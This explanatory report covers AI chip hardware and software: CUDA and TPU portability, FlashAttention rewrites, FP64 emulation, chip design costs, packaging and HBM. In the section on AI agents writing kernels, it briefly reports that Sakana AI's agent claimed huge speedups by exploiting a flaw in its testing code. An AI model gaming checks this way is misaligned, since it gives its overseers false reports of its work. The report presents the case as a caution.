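In late 2017 Intel released a version of Xeon Phi for neural networks, rated at about 14 trillion FP32 operations per second. NVIDIA's Volta was already on sale, with Tensor Cores rated at 125 trillion FP16 operations per second. Xeon Phi could run ordinary PC software, but that software needed extensive tuning to use the chip's vector units well. Intel discontinued the line soon afterwards, though its main processors still have similar vector instructions.

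### What a second life depended on

Every chip here that found a second workload was programmable, but Xeon Phi shows that programmability can't make up for being many times slower than a rival. Memory capacity is a less reliable guide, since Nervana's chip had about 140 times as much memory as Groq's first chip and still failed. The balance of bandwidth and arithmetic in Groq's chip happened to suit a task that became valuable, and NVIDIA's GPUs could supply the memory capacity that the chip lacked.

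Existing CUDA software helped the mining GPUs most, because their new owners could run it immediately. Groq had to write its own compiler and adapt it to Transformers. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA has now added CUDA support for Groq's chips, which removes one reason for customers to avoid them.

A chip's fate also depended on its owner's patience, which had little to do with wealth. Intel could have funded Nervana or Xeon Phi far longer than Groq's investors could fund Groq. But Intel and Tesla had other chips to turn to, while Groq and Cerebras had nothing else to sell. Groq remained little known until early 2024, about eight years after its founding, and might have run out of money if demand for fast text generation had come a few years later.

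There are too few cases to test these explanations properly. Two of the four companies here that relied on on-chip memory for AI have found a substantial market. If the four were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 7% to 93%. But they are not a random sample, because they were among the best funded and best known of more than 100 attempts.

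## How much of the software carries over?

Owners of mining GPUs could put them to new uses quickly because CUDA programs for them already existed, while Groq had to write its own compiler. The closer a layer of software is to the hardware, the less of it can usually be reused on a different chip.

| Layer | What it does | How long it has lasted since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Describes the network, usually in Python | As long as its framework |
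| Framework | Turns the description into operations and handles training | Theano faded by 2017; PyTorch has lasted since then |
| Compiler | Translates programs for a chip | CUDA's compiler throughout; Google's XLA since 2017 |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made operations | Their interfaces often last about a decade, but engineers keep rewriting the contents |
| Kernels | Do one operation each | About two years at full speed |
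| Machine code | Gives the chip its exact instructions | Usually one major chip design |

Krizhevsky wrote AlexNet's kernels for the GTX 580's generation of GPUs and by 2014 had released a new set tuned for Kepler. The network's description has lasted much longer, and PyTorch's image library still includes a version of it.

### How CUDA keeps old programs running

NVIDIA gives each GPU design a version number called its compute capability. Its *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026) explains that machine code for version 8.0 also runs on version 8.6 but not on 9.0. Under this rule alone, software companies would have to rebuild their programs for almost every new generation.

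CUDA avoids this with PTX, an intermediate code that resembles machine code but isn't tied to a particular chip. The idea goes back at least to IBM's System/360 computers, which shared an instruction set even though their internal designs differed (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025, *Beyond Moore's Law*).

A CUDA program can contain both PTX and machine code for several GPUs. When the program launches a kernel, CUDA uses the machine code that best fits the GPU. If none fits, the driver (the software that operates the GPU) compiles the PTX into machine code at that point and saves the result for next time. If there is no PTX either, the kernel can't run.

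NVIDIA demonstrates this with a small program that prints a greeting from the GPU. The program contained PTX for version 5.2, a design from 2014, and ran correctly on a version 8.9 card. NVIDIA then rebuilt it with only machine code for version 7.5. The program still printed the card's name and finished normally, but the greeting was missing. It didn't report that the kernel had failed because it had no error checks.

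Programs built with any CUDA release from 2.1 to 12.8 can run on Blackwell if they include PTX. CUDA 2.1 dates from early 2009, so a kernel from the time of Raina and colleagues' experiments could still run on a chip released 15 years later. It might need small corrections if its programmer assumed that the 32 threads in a set always advance together, which has not been true since Volta. NVIDIA provides a compiler option that restores the older behaviour.

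Compiling on the spot can also make models run unpredictably while their kernels compile for the first time. Modular, which makes AI programming tools, stopped relying on it for this reason, according to the company's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*.

NVIDIA's compatibility guarantee has had a large gap since Hopper. Some Hopper features work only on that chip, even in PTX. The guarantee is weakest for Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of AI's arithmetic, because most of these features involve them.

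With Blackwell, NVIDIA made software slightly more portable by introducing a category of features that also work on later chips with the same major version number. Blackwell's data-centre chips are versions 10.0 and 10.3, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* gives Rubin the number 107, meaning 10.7. By NVIDIA's rule, Blackwell code that uses only these shared features should run on Rubin.

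### Where support ends

CUDA 13.0 dropped support for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* dates Maxwell to early 2014, so NVIDIA's new compiler releases supported it for about eleven years, but supported Volta, the first design with Tensor Cores, for only eight.

NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* stresses that the old chips still work. Developers can still build programs for them with CUDA 12.9, and the last compatible driver, version 580, will receive updates until mid-2028. Other software has dropped support for the chips at different times.

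| Support for Volta | When it ends | What owners can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of CUDA | August 2025 | Stay on CUDA 12.9 |
| Ready-made copies of PyTorch | From PyTorch 2.15 | Stay on 2.14 or compile PyTorch themselves |
| Driver updates | Mid-2028 | Keep the last driver, without further fixes |

When a library drops support for a chip, software that depends on the library can be forced to do the same. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, dropped Volta from its newer releases. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that PyTorch could not update cuDNN while keeping Volta, so its developers removed Volta from the CUDA 12.8 builds. They kept an older build going until release 2.14, and in PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) they promise to keep testing that PyTorch compiles with CUDA 12. The developers of Rust, a general-purpose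 programming language, also dropped support for older NVIDIA chips and drivers, as Kjeka (2026) announced in *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target*.

Old and new chips also become hard to combine. Volta can't use a driver newer than 580, while NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.5*, which brought full support for Rubin, requires driver 620 for newly supported hardware. An operator with both chips would have to put them in separate machines.

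A Volta card can therefore run its existing programs for at least eleven years after its release. Its owners can benefit from new software for a shorter time, and anyone who wants to run a new type of model on it may have to adapt the software themselves.

### How TPU programs carry over

Google does not try to keep old machine code working on new TPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues call such backward compatibility "superfluous". Google makes the chips' instructions longer whenever it adds units for them to control. The instructions were 322 bits long on TPU v2 and are more than 50% longer on Ironwood.

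The XLA compiler lets programs carry over from one TPU generation to the next. Every training TPU has used it, though the framework programmers write in has changed. They first used TensorFlow, Google's framework, and a "bridge" translated their programs into XLA's own intermediate form. Most now use JAX, a newer framework built around XLA. XLA combines neighbouring operations so that data makes fewer trips to memory, then produces instructions for the particular TPU.

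XLA can also hide changes in the hardware. Since TPU v4, it has been able to present a chip's two TensorCores as one large core, so a program doesn't have to divide its work between them.

This approach suits Google because it has the source code of its own models and can recompile them whenever it installs new chips. Some of NVIDIA's customers sell finished programs and may never see the machines that run them, so they need PTX more. But the two systems have become more alike now that Google has added Pallas, a language that gives programmers finer control over TPU kernels. Kernels written in Pallas probably need more adjustment between chip generations than ordinary JAX code does.

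### What FlashAttention calculates

FlashAttention, a widely used set of kernels for the attention step in Transformers, shows that software can run on a chip without running efficiently. Attention averages the tokens' values, weighted by the proportions from softmax. Because it compares every token with every other token, one attention calculation on 32,768 tokens produces more than a billion scores, or 2.1 GB in a 16-bit format. A simple program writes them all to main memory and reads them back.

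FlashAttention works through the scores in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. Softmax needs the sum over all the scores before it can give any final proportion, so FlashAttention keeps running totals and corrects them as it goes.

Suppose one token's scores are 1, 2 and 4, the matching values are 10, 20 and 40, and each weight is two raised to the power of the score. The first block contains the scores 1 and 2. To keep the numbers small, the kernel first subtracts the largest score so far from each score, which gives weights of 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and 2⁰ = 1. The weights add up to 1.5 and the weighted values to 25.

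The second block contains the score 4, a new maximum. The kernel multiplies both totals by 2^(2−4) = 0.25, which turns them into 0.375 and 6.25. It then adds the new weight of 1 to the first total and the new value of 40 to the second. The answer is 46.25 / 1.375 = 33.6, exactly the same as processing all three scores together.

FlashAttention's method has not changed since Dao and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The original version reached 30% to 50% of the A100's peak speed when running a network forward. In 2023, FlashAttention-2 divided the work better between the chip's core groups. Engineers have since had to write a new version for each major data-centre chip design.

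| GPU | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | FlashAttention-2 | Version written for that GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 312 | about 218 (70%) | FlashAttention-2 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 989 | about 350 (35%) | FlashAttention-3: 740 (75%) |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | at most about 450 (20%) | FlashAttention-4: 1,613 (71%) |

The A100 and H100 figures are from the blog post *FlashAttention-3*. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues later got FlashAttention-3 to 85% of the H100's peak. The FlashAttention-4 figure is from *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA measured FlashAttention-4 at 3.6 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on a B200, so FlashAttention-2 runs there at about 450 trillion operations per second or less.

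FlashAttention-2 got faster on each new chip without a rewrite, but its speed only about doubled from the A100 to the B200, while the chips' peak speed rose sevenfold. FlashAttention-3 does not run on a B200 because it depends on Hopper's special matrix instructions.

### Why each chip needed a rewrite

On Hopper, the old matrix instruction could reach only about two-thirds of the Tensor Cores' peak speed. Switching to the new instruction and the Tensor Memory Accelerator raised the speed from 350 trillion operations per second to 540–570 trillion.

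The next problem was softmax, which requires exponentials. The H100 can do 256 times as many matrix operations per second as exponentials. Attention typically needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix products. FlashAttention-3 has two groups of threads take turns, so that one uses the Tensor Cores while the other calculates softmax. This brought the speed to about 620, and overlapping the two within each group brought it to between 640 and 660. Those speeds are for one problem size, while the 740 in the table is the highest speed the blog post reports.

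In Blackwell, NVIDIA doubled the speed of each core group's Tensor Cores but not of its exponential unit, which upset this balance. Zadouri and colleagues calculated how many clock cycles a block of 128 × 128 scores takes when each token is described by 128 numbers. The same formula gives the Hopper figures.

| Work for one block | Hopper (cycles) | B200 (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 4 × 128³ / 4,096 = 2,048 | 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 |
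| Exponentials | 128² / 16 = 1,024 | 128² / 16 = 1,024 |

If a kernel did these jobs one after the other, a block would take 3,072 cycles on Hopper and 2,048 on the B200. The kernel would run only 1.5 times as fast on the B200, even though the Tensor Cores are twice as fast. With perfect overlap, it would run twice as fast, and neither unit would be idle on the B200.

Zadouri and colleagues therefore moved some exponentials to the ordinary multiply-add circuits. They split each exponent into a whole number and a fraction. The whole number only changes the exponent bits of the result, and a short polynomial approximates the fraction's contribution. With a cubic polynomial, the largest error after rounding to BF16 was 0.390%, compared with 0.389% for the hardware unit. They also skipped unnecessary corrections to the running totals.

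The engineers made other changes because Blackwell's Tensor Cores write results to the separate memory that NVIDIA added for them, instead of to registers as Hopper's do. Blackwell's blocks are also twice as large, so the engineers had to divide the work among the threads differently.

The B300, a later Blackwell chip, calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200 (*FLAMIA*, 2026), so the polynomial is less useful there. Shorter number formats widen the gap between Tensor Core speed and exponential speed. *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes a 4-bit attention kernel for Blackwell, whose Tensor Cores are up to four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. On the B200, the time spent on exponentials offset most of that speedup.

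Even chips that share a name can need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) explains that Blackwell gaming cards lack the extra Tensor Core memory found in Blackwell data-centre chips, so a kernel written for the gaming cards cannot make full use of a data-centre chip. Older chips also benefit less from new kernels. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that FlashAttention gives only modest gains on older hardware and that Ampere cannot use FlashAttention-3's FP8 mode.

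These rewrites matter less to most users than to the few engineers who do them, because a researcher whose model calls a library's attention function gets the improvement by updating the library. NVIDIA's cuDNN, for example, was already within about 30% of FlashAttention-4's performance on the B200, and newer versions have adopted many of FlashAttention-4's techniques and roughly match it. The new kernels also reuse earlier work. *FLAMIA* started from the Attn-QAT kernel, which extended FlashAttention-4.

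The delay in getting software written for a new chip is harder to avoid. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 each appeared about two years after NVIDIA announced the chip they were for. Software for a new kind of network could take longer if no popular library supports it, and until it arrived, the chip's owners would get only part of the speed they had paid for.

### Moving to another company's chips

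PTX doesn't help someone switching from NVIDIA to another company's chips, because those chips don't officially support it. Model code can often be reused, since PyTorch supports AMD's GPUs and XLA compiles for GPUs as well as TPUs. AMD also offers a tool that translates CUDA source code into its own, very similar language, but kernels that depend on NVIDIA's Tensor Core instructions need to be rewritten.

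The method behind a kernel can still carry over. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) presents FlashAttention for XDNA, an AI accelerator that AMD builds into PC processors. The algorithm processes the tokens in blocks and corrects running totals, as it does on NVIDIA's GPUs, but programmers fit those steps to the chip's memory and arithmetic units differently.

Companies seldom publish what such a move costs them, but the speed lost by writing more portable code is easier to measure. Kernels written in Triton, a higher-level language, can be compiled for both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. On a B200, Zadouri and colleagues found that FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version in the forward pass, even though the Triton version used instructions specific to the B200. A company that accepted such a loss would need more than twice as many chips for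 its attention work. Attention is only part of a model, though, and ordinary matrix products are easier for a compiler to handle well.

Moving software between chips can also introduce errors. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. In September 2025 it explained that a bug in XLA had made some models on TPUs choose the wrong tokens. The bug affected an operation that quickly finds the most likely next tokens. It was hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings. An operator that uses three kinds of chip has to check for such faults on each of them.

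AI agents have begun to reduce the labour involved. Kernels suit them because a program can check whether a new version gives the right answer and measure how long it takes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had found a better way to divide up matrix products in a TPU kernel. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which shortened the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. Google said the agent took days to do work that had taken engineers weeks or months.

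The automatic check has to be sound, however. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its agent had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's standard operations. It later acknowledged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the testing code.

Both cases are from 2025, and coding agents have become much more capable since then. *CAKE* (2026) is about redesigning compilers to work with these agents. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that already worked on its chip, which is easier than moving a whole system to another company's hardware. If agents can move whole systems reliably, NVIDIA's existing software will be a weaker reason to stay with its chips. The hardware would still limit performance, since no kernel can exceed the roofline.

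### Getting FP64 from short numbers

Software can also let an old workload run on hardware that no longer suits it. Physical simulations often need FP64, and NVIDIA has cut back the circuits for it. The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, builds an accurate matrix product from many less precise ones.

Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers but can add longer numbers. It has to multiply the row (1234, 5678) by the column (4321, 8765), which gives one entry of a matrix product. The software cuts each number into two slices, so 1234 becomes 12 and 34.

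| Slices | Calculation | Place value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High × high | 12 × 43 + 56 × 87 = 5,388 | 10,000 | 53,880,000 |
| High × low | 12 × 21 + 56 × 65 = 3,892 | 100 | 389,200 |
| Low × high | 34 × 43 + 78 × 87 = 8,248 | 100 | 824,800 |
| Low × low | 34 × 21 + 78 × 65 = 5,784 | 1 | 5,784 |

The contributions add up to 55,099,784, which is the exact answer. Leaving out the last product would save a quarter of the work and cause an error of about 0.01%, so the user can trade accuracy for speed.

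An FP64 number has 53 significant bits. An 8-bit integer holds seven bits and a sign, so eight slices are enough to represent an FP64 number if the numbers in each row or column are of similar size. Eight slices of each matrix make 64 products, but 28 are too small to matter much, which leaves 36. Tensor Cores add 8-bit products in 32-bit integers without rounding, so the only errors come from the slices and products that the software leaves out and from the final addition.

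The scheme is faster than using FP64 directly only if a chip is more than about 36 times faster with 8-bit integers than with FP64. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would give about 55 trillion emulated FP64 operations, fewer than the 67 trillion its FP64 Tensor Cores can do directly. Chips with fewer FP64 circuits benefit much more. In 2024 Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota used the scheme to make a quantum circuit simulation up to 4.33 times faster on NVIDIA's consumer GPUs while keeping FP64 accuracy. NVIDIA now includes FP64 emulation in its matrix library, and rates Rubin at 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second in matrix products, six times the rating of its FP64 circuits.

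Scientific users have good reason to be cautious about such figures, because many simulations spend little time on large matrix products. They update points on a grid or work with matrices that are mostly zeros, and the Ozaki scheme doesn't help with those steps. Much of that work is memory-bound, so it may not need a high FP64 rate, but the parts that need one still depend on the ordinary FP64 circuits.

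Accuracy is also less certain when the numbers in a row differ greatly in size. All the numbers in a row share one scale, so a row containing both 12,340,000 and 1,234 would need four two-digit slices to keep every digit. If the column also needed four, the number of products would rise from 4 to 16. Inspecting the data and adding slices takes time, but without enough slices the software may lose the small numbers. The software also needs separate checks for infinities and invalid results, which FP64 hardware handles automatically.

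Emulation can also double the memory needed for input matrices, because eight one-byte slices take up as much space as the original FP64 number and a program may store both. For simulations dominated by large matrix products, emulation can more than replace the circuits that NVIDIA removed, but a weather model that mostly updates a grid would gain very little.

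## What do redesigning chips and retooling factories cost?

Better software can make up for some of what a chip lacks, as the Ozaki scheme does for FP64, but it can't add memory or bandwidth, so a workload that needs much more of either needs a new chip. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that designing, making and installing an accelerator takes two to three years. Google was already using Transformers widely 15 months after their publication, so a chip begun on the day of publication would have arrived 9 to 21 months after that widespread use.

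### From plans to working machines

Engineers first decide how much arithmetic, memory and bandwidth the chip needs and simulate the programs it will probably run. They then describe its circuits in a hardware language, check that the circuits give the right results, and work out where every transistor and wire will go. The layout has to follow the rules of one process node. Finally, they send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

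The factory first makes a set of masks, which work like stencils. An advanced chip can have more than 60 layers printed with light, each of which needs its own mask, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. A tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, unless the customer pays extra for speed, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*.

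The first chips often have faults. Each correction needs at least some new masks and another production run, which takes a few months. Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 but did not launch it until April 2021, after six revisions. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, first ran in June 2020, and two years later Intel was on the twelfth revision. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA often finishes this stage in less than a year because it simulates its designs thoroughly beforehand. Even so, NVIDIA had to change a mask for Blackwell in 2024 because too few of the chips worked.

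Installation adds more time. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place, so one late part delayed the whole machine. From TPU v4 onwards, optical switches have let Google start using each group of 64 chips separately.

### What a design costs

The most widely quoted estimates of design cost come from a consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* gives IBS's 2020 figures for three nodes, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives a later IBS figure for 2 nm. The mask costs in the table come from SemiAnalysis and date from 2022.

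| Process node | Whole design (IBS) | One set of masks (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | Not given | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nm | Not given | Over $1 million |
| 7 nm | $222 million | Over $10 million |
| 5 nm | $436 million | Not given |
| 3 nm | $650 million | About $40 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million | Not given |

Masks have become much more expensive, but at 3 nm they make up only about 6% of IBS's total. Labour costs far more. IBS attributed $314 million of the $725 million for a 2 nm chip to software and $154 million to verification (checking the design), which together make up 65% of the cost.

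SemiAnalysis thinks figures like these are far too high. It has worked with several startups that designed 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software and tape-out. That is roughly a quarter to a third of IBS's estimate, and within Hooker's range for a next-generation chip.

People in the industry have argued for years about what a chip costs to design. In 2014, the trade site Design & Reuse wrote that projections for a leading-edge chip ran up to $300 million, but that the real cost was usually $20 million to $50 million if the company had plenty of existing circuit designs to reuse. Semico, a market research firm, objected to a similar cost chart, asking whether it showed a company's first design at a node and whether the chip was the largest and most complex one possible. Design & Reuse quotes Semico as saying that nobody should apply the cost of one design to the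 whole industry.

Reusing existing designs probably explains much of the disagreement. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that IBS's $725 million is the cost for a company that starts with no designs of its own. Few established chip makers are in that position. Google, for example, has kept reusing the layout of TPU v2.

But an ambitious chip can cost more than the estimates for its node. NVIDIA spent at least $400 million on the G80, a new basic design, even though masks for its 90 nm process were cheap. A company that wants to change how its chips work for a new kind of AI is probably closer to NVIDIA's situation than to that of a startup assembling ready-made parts.

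NVIDIA does not publish the cost of designing individual chips, but it does report its total research spending. NVIDIA (2026) reported $18.5 billion for the year to January 2026, up from $12.9 billion the year before. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported another $13.4 billion for the following six months. The company's annual report puts its research spending since its founding at more than $76.7 billion, about a quarter of it in the year to January 2026.

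That money also pays for processors, networking chips, software and products for cars, and the Rubin platform alone includes six new chips. The spending still came to less than 9% of revenue. NVIDIA can afford to keep redesigning its GPUs for AI because it sells so many of them.

NVIDIA's accounts also show the cost of buying a design instead of creating one. By July 2026 it had paid Groq $15.9 billion, nearly as much as it spends on research in a year and far more than any estimate of the cost of designing a chip. NVIDIA was presumably also paying for Groq's engineers, the time saved, and the removal of a rival.

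### Dividing the cost among the chips

The more chips a company sells, the less a redesign adds to the cost of each one. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the cost of designing OpenAI's first chip at about $500 million. That adds about $5,000 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips, or $250 if spread over two million.

Groq's first card had a list price of $20,000. At that price, a design cost of $5,000 per chip would be a quarter of the revenue from each card, and $250 would be just over 1%. Even a cheap design is expensive per chip for a company with very few customers, since $50 million spread over 10,000 chips also comes to $5,000 each.

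A company that sells millions of chips can therefore redesign them when algorithms change. Spending another $500 million adds about $250 to the cost of each of the next two million chips. A company that sells 100,000 depends on its design staying useful for longer, yet small companies have often chosen the narrowest designs because they needed some advantage over NVIDIA.

Companies can also limit redesign work by dividing a chip into several dies. Semiconductor Engineering notes that analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, can stay on whichever manufacturing node suits them while engineers move the rest of the product to a newer one. A change in AI would then require new arithmetic dies but perhaps not new communication dies.

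### Have AI tools shortened the work?

By 2026, AI had shortened chip design, though probably by less than the best-known example suggests. In June, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with Broadcom. OpenAI said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because its own models sped up some of the design and optimization. It believes this is the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance ASIC.

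Google's two to three years includes manufacturing and installation, so it can't be compared directly with nine months to tape-out. Getting the first chips takes another six months, for a total of 15. Google built its first TPU in no more than 15 months without such tools, though that chip was simpler and used an older node.

The starting date is also uncertain. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI was already working with Broadcom and had about 20 chip engineers. In February 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI would finish its first design within months. Either the company later started again or the nine months exclude substantial earlier work. OpenAI planned to install the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026, at least 26 months after the project began and within Google's usual range.

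Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the chip design cycle from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. The article puts the industry's spending on design labour at more than $80 billion a year, which is a strong incentive to automate the work. But it also reports that most real chip designs are proprietary, so AI developers can't easily train on them.

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip design software, all sell AI agents for chip design. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing (2026) finds that the companies define "autonomous" differently and that all their agents still depend on older tools. This dependence is useful because established software can check an agent's circuits before anyone pays for masks.

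Amdahl's law limits what faster design can achieve. Suppose design takes 21 months, and manufacturing, testing and installation take another 9. Halving the design time would cut the total from 30 months to 19.5, and eliminating it would still leave 9. AI may also speed up testing, but each wafer still has to go through hundreds of physical steps.

Faster design makes it less risky to build a chip for one workload. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a blank-slate design for language models. If the chip can be replaced within about a year and a half, OpenAI has less reason to design it for later AI.

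### Why one factory can print many designs

A factory builds a chip by repeatedly coating a wafer with light-sensitive material, shining light through a mask to print a pattern, and adding or etching away material where the pattern allows. Each design needs its own masks, but designs for the same process node share the machines and most of their settings. A factory can therefore switch from a phone processor to an AI accelerator by changing the masks, if both are designed for the same node.

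Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's early data-centre GPUs used standard nodes, while its recent ones use processes tailored to NVIDIA, such as TSMC's 4NP. These processes are versions of TSMC's ordinary nodes, so NVIDIA still benefits from equipment and experience that other customers helped pay for.

This flexibility doesn't extend to older nodes. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the older ultraviolet printing method was good enough for 7 nm but not for 5 nm, where factories need scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). A 40 nm line has no EUV scanners, so it can't produce a current AI chip with any set of masks.

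A 2 nm factory making 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, compared with about $20 billion at 3 nm, according to an IBS estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. TechSpot attributes the difference mainly to additional EUV machines. The manufacturer also has to pay to develop the process. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* estimates that this cost grows by close to 30% per node and projects that it will approach $10 billion for a future 0.7 nm process.

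### How phones paid for AI's process nodes

For most of the past decade, phone makers were the first large customers for TSMC's new nodes, and AI chip designers followed about two years later.

| TSMC node | Early phone chip | NVIDIA data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Apple A12, 2018 | A100, 2020 |
| 5 nm family | Apple A14, 2020 | H100, 2022 |
| 3 nm family | Apple A17 Pro, 2023 | Rubin, 2026 |

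Demand for phone chips could use a whole factory's capacity. An A17 Pro measures 105 square millimetres, and Tom's Hardware calculates that 586 of them fit on one wafer. If 85% work, a factory making 50,000 wafers a month produces 586 × 0.85 × 50,000 × 12, or almost 300 million phone chips a year. No AI chip had sales on that scale when these nodes were new.

An immature manufacturing process also ruins a smaller share of small chips than of large ones. A simple model assumes that defects fall randomly on the wafer, so the share of chips with no defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, and about 63 fit on a wafer. The defect rates below are illustrative.

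| Process | Defects per square centimetre | Flawless phone chips | Flawless H100-sized chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 59% | 2% |
| Mature | 0.1 | 90% | 44% |

At the higher defect rate, a wafer yields about 347 good phone chips but only one flawless chip the size of an H100. TSMC could therefore make phone chips first and earn money while it found the sources of defects. NVIDIA sells H100s with some core groups switched off, and Google gave Ironwood's matrix units a spare row, so a chip with a defect is often still usable.

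High-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators and processors for PCs and servers, has overtaken phones as TSMC's largest source of revenue. Its share rose from 33% in 2020 to 51% in 2024, while the share from phones fell from 48% to 35%. Sales of AI chips now pay for much of the development of new nodes, and future phones will benefit.

### Advanced packaging came from programmable chips

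TSMC's main advanced packaging technology for AI is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places several dies side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains only wiring. The factory makes this wiring in much the same way as a chip's, so it is far finer than a circuit board's wiring and can carry much more data between the dies.

The first product was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure after they buy it. Xilinx announced the Virtex-7 2000T in 2010 and shipped it a year later. Its 6.8 billion transistors were spread over four dies because a single die that large would have been very hard to make without defects. PCD&F, a trade magazine, lists its uses as combining several chips into one, replacing ASICs, and testing ASIC designs before manufacture. Customers who had needed several FPGAs on a board could replace them with one package that had faster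 connections and used less power.

Chip designers already knew about silicon interposers, but many doubted that anyone could supply enough of them. PCD&F described the arrangement between Xilinx, TSMC and the packaging company Amkor as the first commercial path to the technology. TSMC had Xilinx's 2000T FPGA in volume production by early 2013. Such FPGAs sell in small numbers at high prices, so Xilinx could afford a packaging method that would have been too expensive for a phone.

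NVIDIA adopted CoWoS in 2016 for the P100, its first Pascal data-centre GPU. According to WikiChip, the interposer has an area of 1,200 square millimetres, with room for the GPU and four stacks of memory. Fujitsu and NEC used CoWoS for supercomputer processors, and Intel used it for the Nervana chip that it soon abandoned. By August 2019, TSMC counted more than 60 CoWoS designs in production or development.

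AI developers adopted a packaging method that had already been in production for several years. It carried over well because the interposer moves a lot of data over a short distance regardless of what the dies calculate.

### HBM came from a gaming card

HBM first went on sale in June 2015 in AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a graphics card for games. SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, made the memory. Ordinary graphics memory reaches high speeds by sending data very quickly over a fairly small number of wires. HBM sends it more slowly over many more wires, which saves energy. Each stack on the Fury X had 1,024 data wires, carrying a billion bits per second each:

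4 stacks × 1,024 wires × 1 billion bits / 8 = 512 billion bytes per second

Few circuit boards could hold 4,096 such wires between a processor and its memory, so HBM needs an interposer or something similar. The Fury X used an interposer from UMC, another Taiwanese manufacturer. A year later, NVIDIA's P100 combined CoWoS with second-generation HBM.

Gaming cards used HBM only briefly. The Fury X had only 4 GB of it, and after a few more gaming cards AMD returned to ordinary graphics memory, which is cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's desktop cards also still use ordinary graphics memory. The first product with HBM was a gaming card, but HBM became a large business because buyers of data-centre chips would pay more for bandwidth.

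### Converting factories

A factory that makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, can use most of its existing machines to make HBM, because HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. But it also needs new masks, and it needs additional equipment and space to drill tiny vertical holes through each die, fill them with metal, then thin the dies, stack them and test the stack.

HBM also uses more silicon per bit. Micron, an American memory maker, said in 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers, to supply the same number of bits. If a factory making 100,000 DDR5 wafers a month moves 20,000 of them to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 20%, and the HBM replaces only a third of the lost bits. The factory's total bit output is therefore about 13% lower, even after the conversion is complete.

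Samsung has carried out or planned two other large conversions in 2026. *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026), an article in the trade paper Digitimes, describes one of them. Samsung shut an older factory in South Korea that made NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, moved out the equipment, and is expanding DRAM production at the site. General-purpose DRAM capacity should rise by about 15% by the end of 2026, but Samsung gave up all of the factory's flash output.

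The other conversion keeps the same type of product, flash memory. *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites South Korean reports that Samsung plans to convert part of the sixth-generation flash lines at its second Xi'an factory to the ninth generation and add electroplating equipment. The plan would raise monthly output of the newer flash from about 10,000 wafers to 50,000 within a year, whereas a new factory would take three to five years. The demand comes largely from AI data centres, which need fast storage drives.

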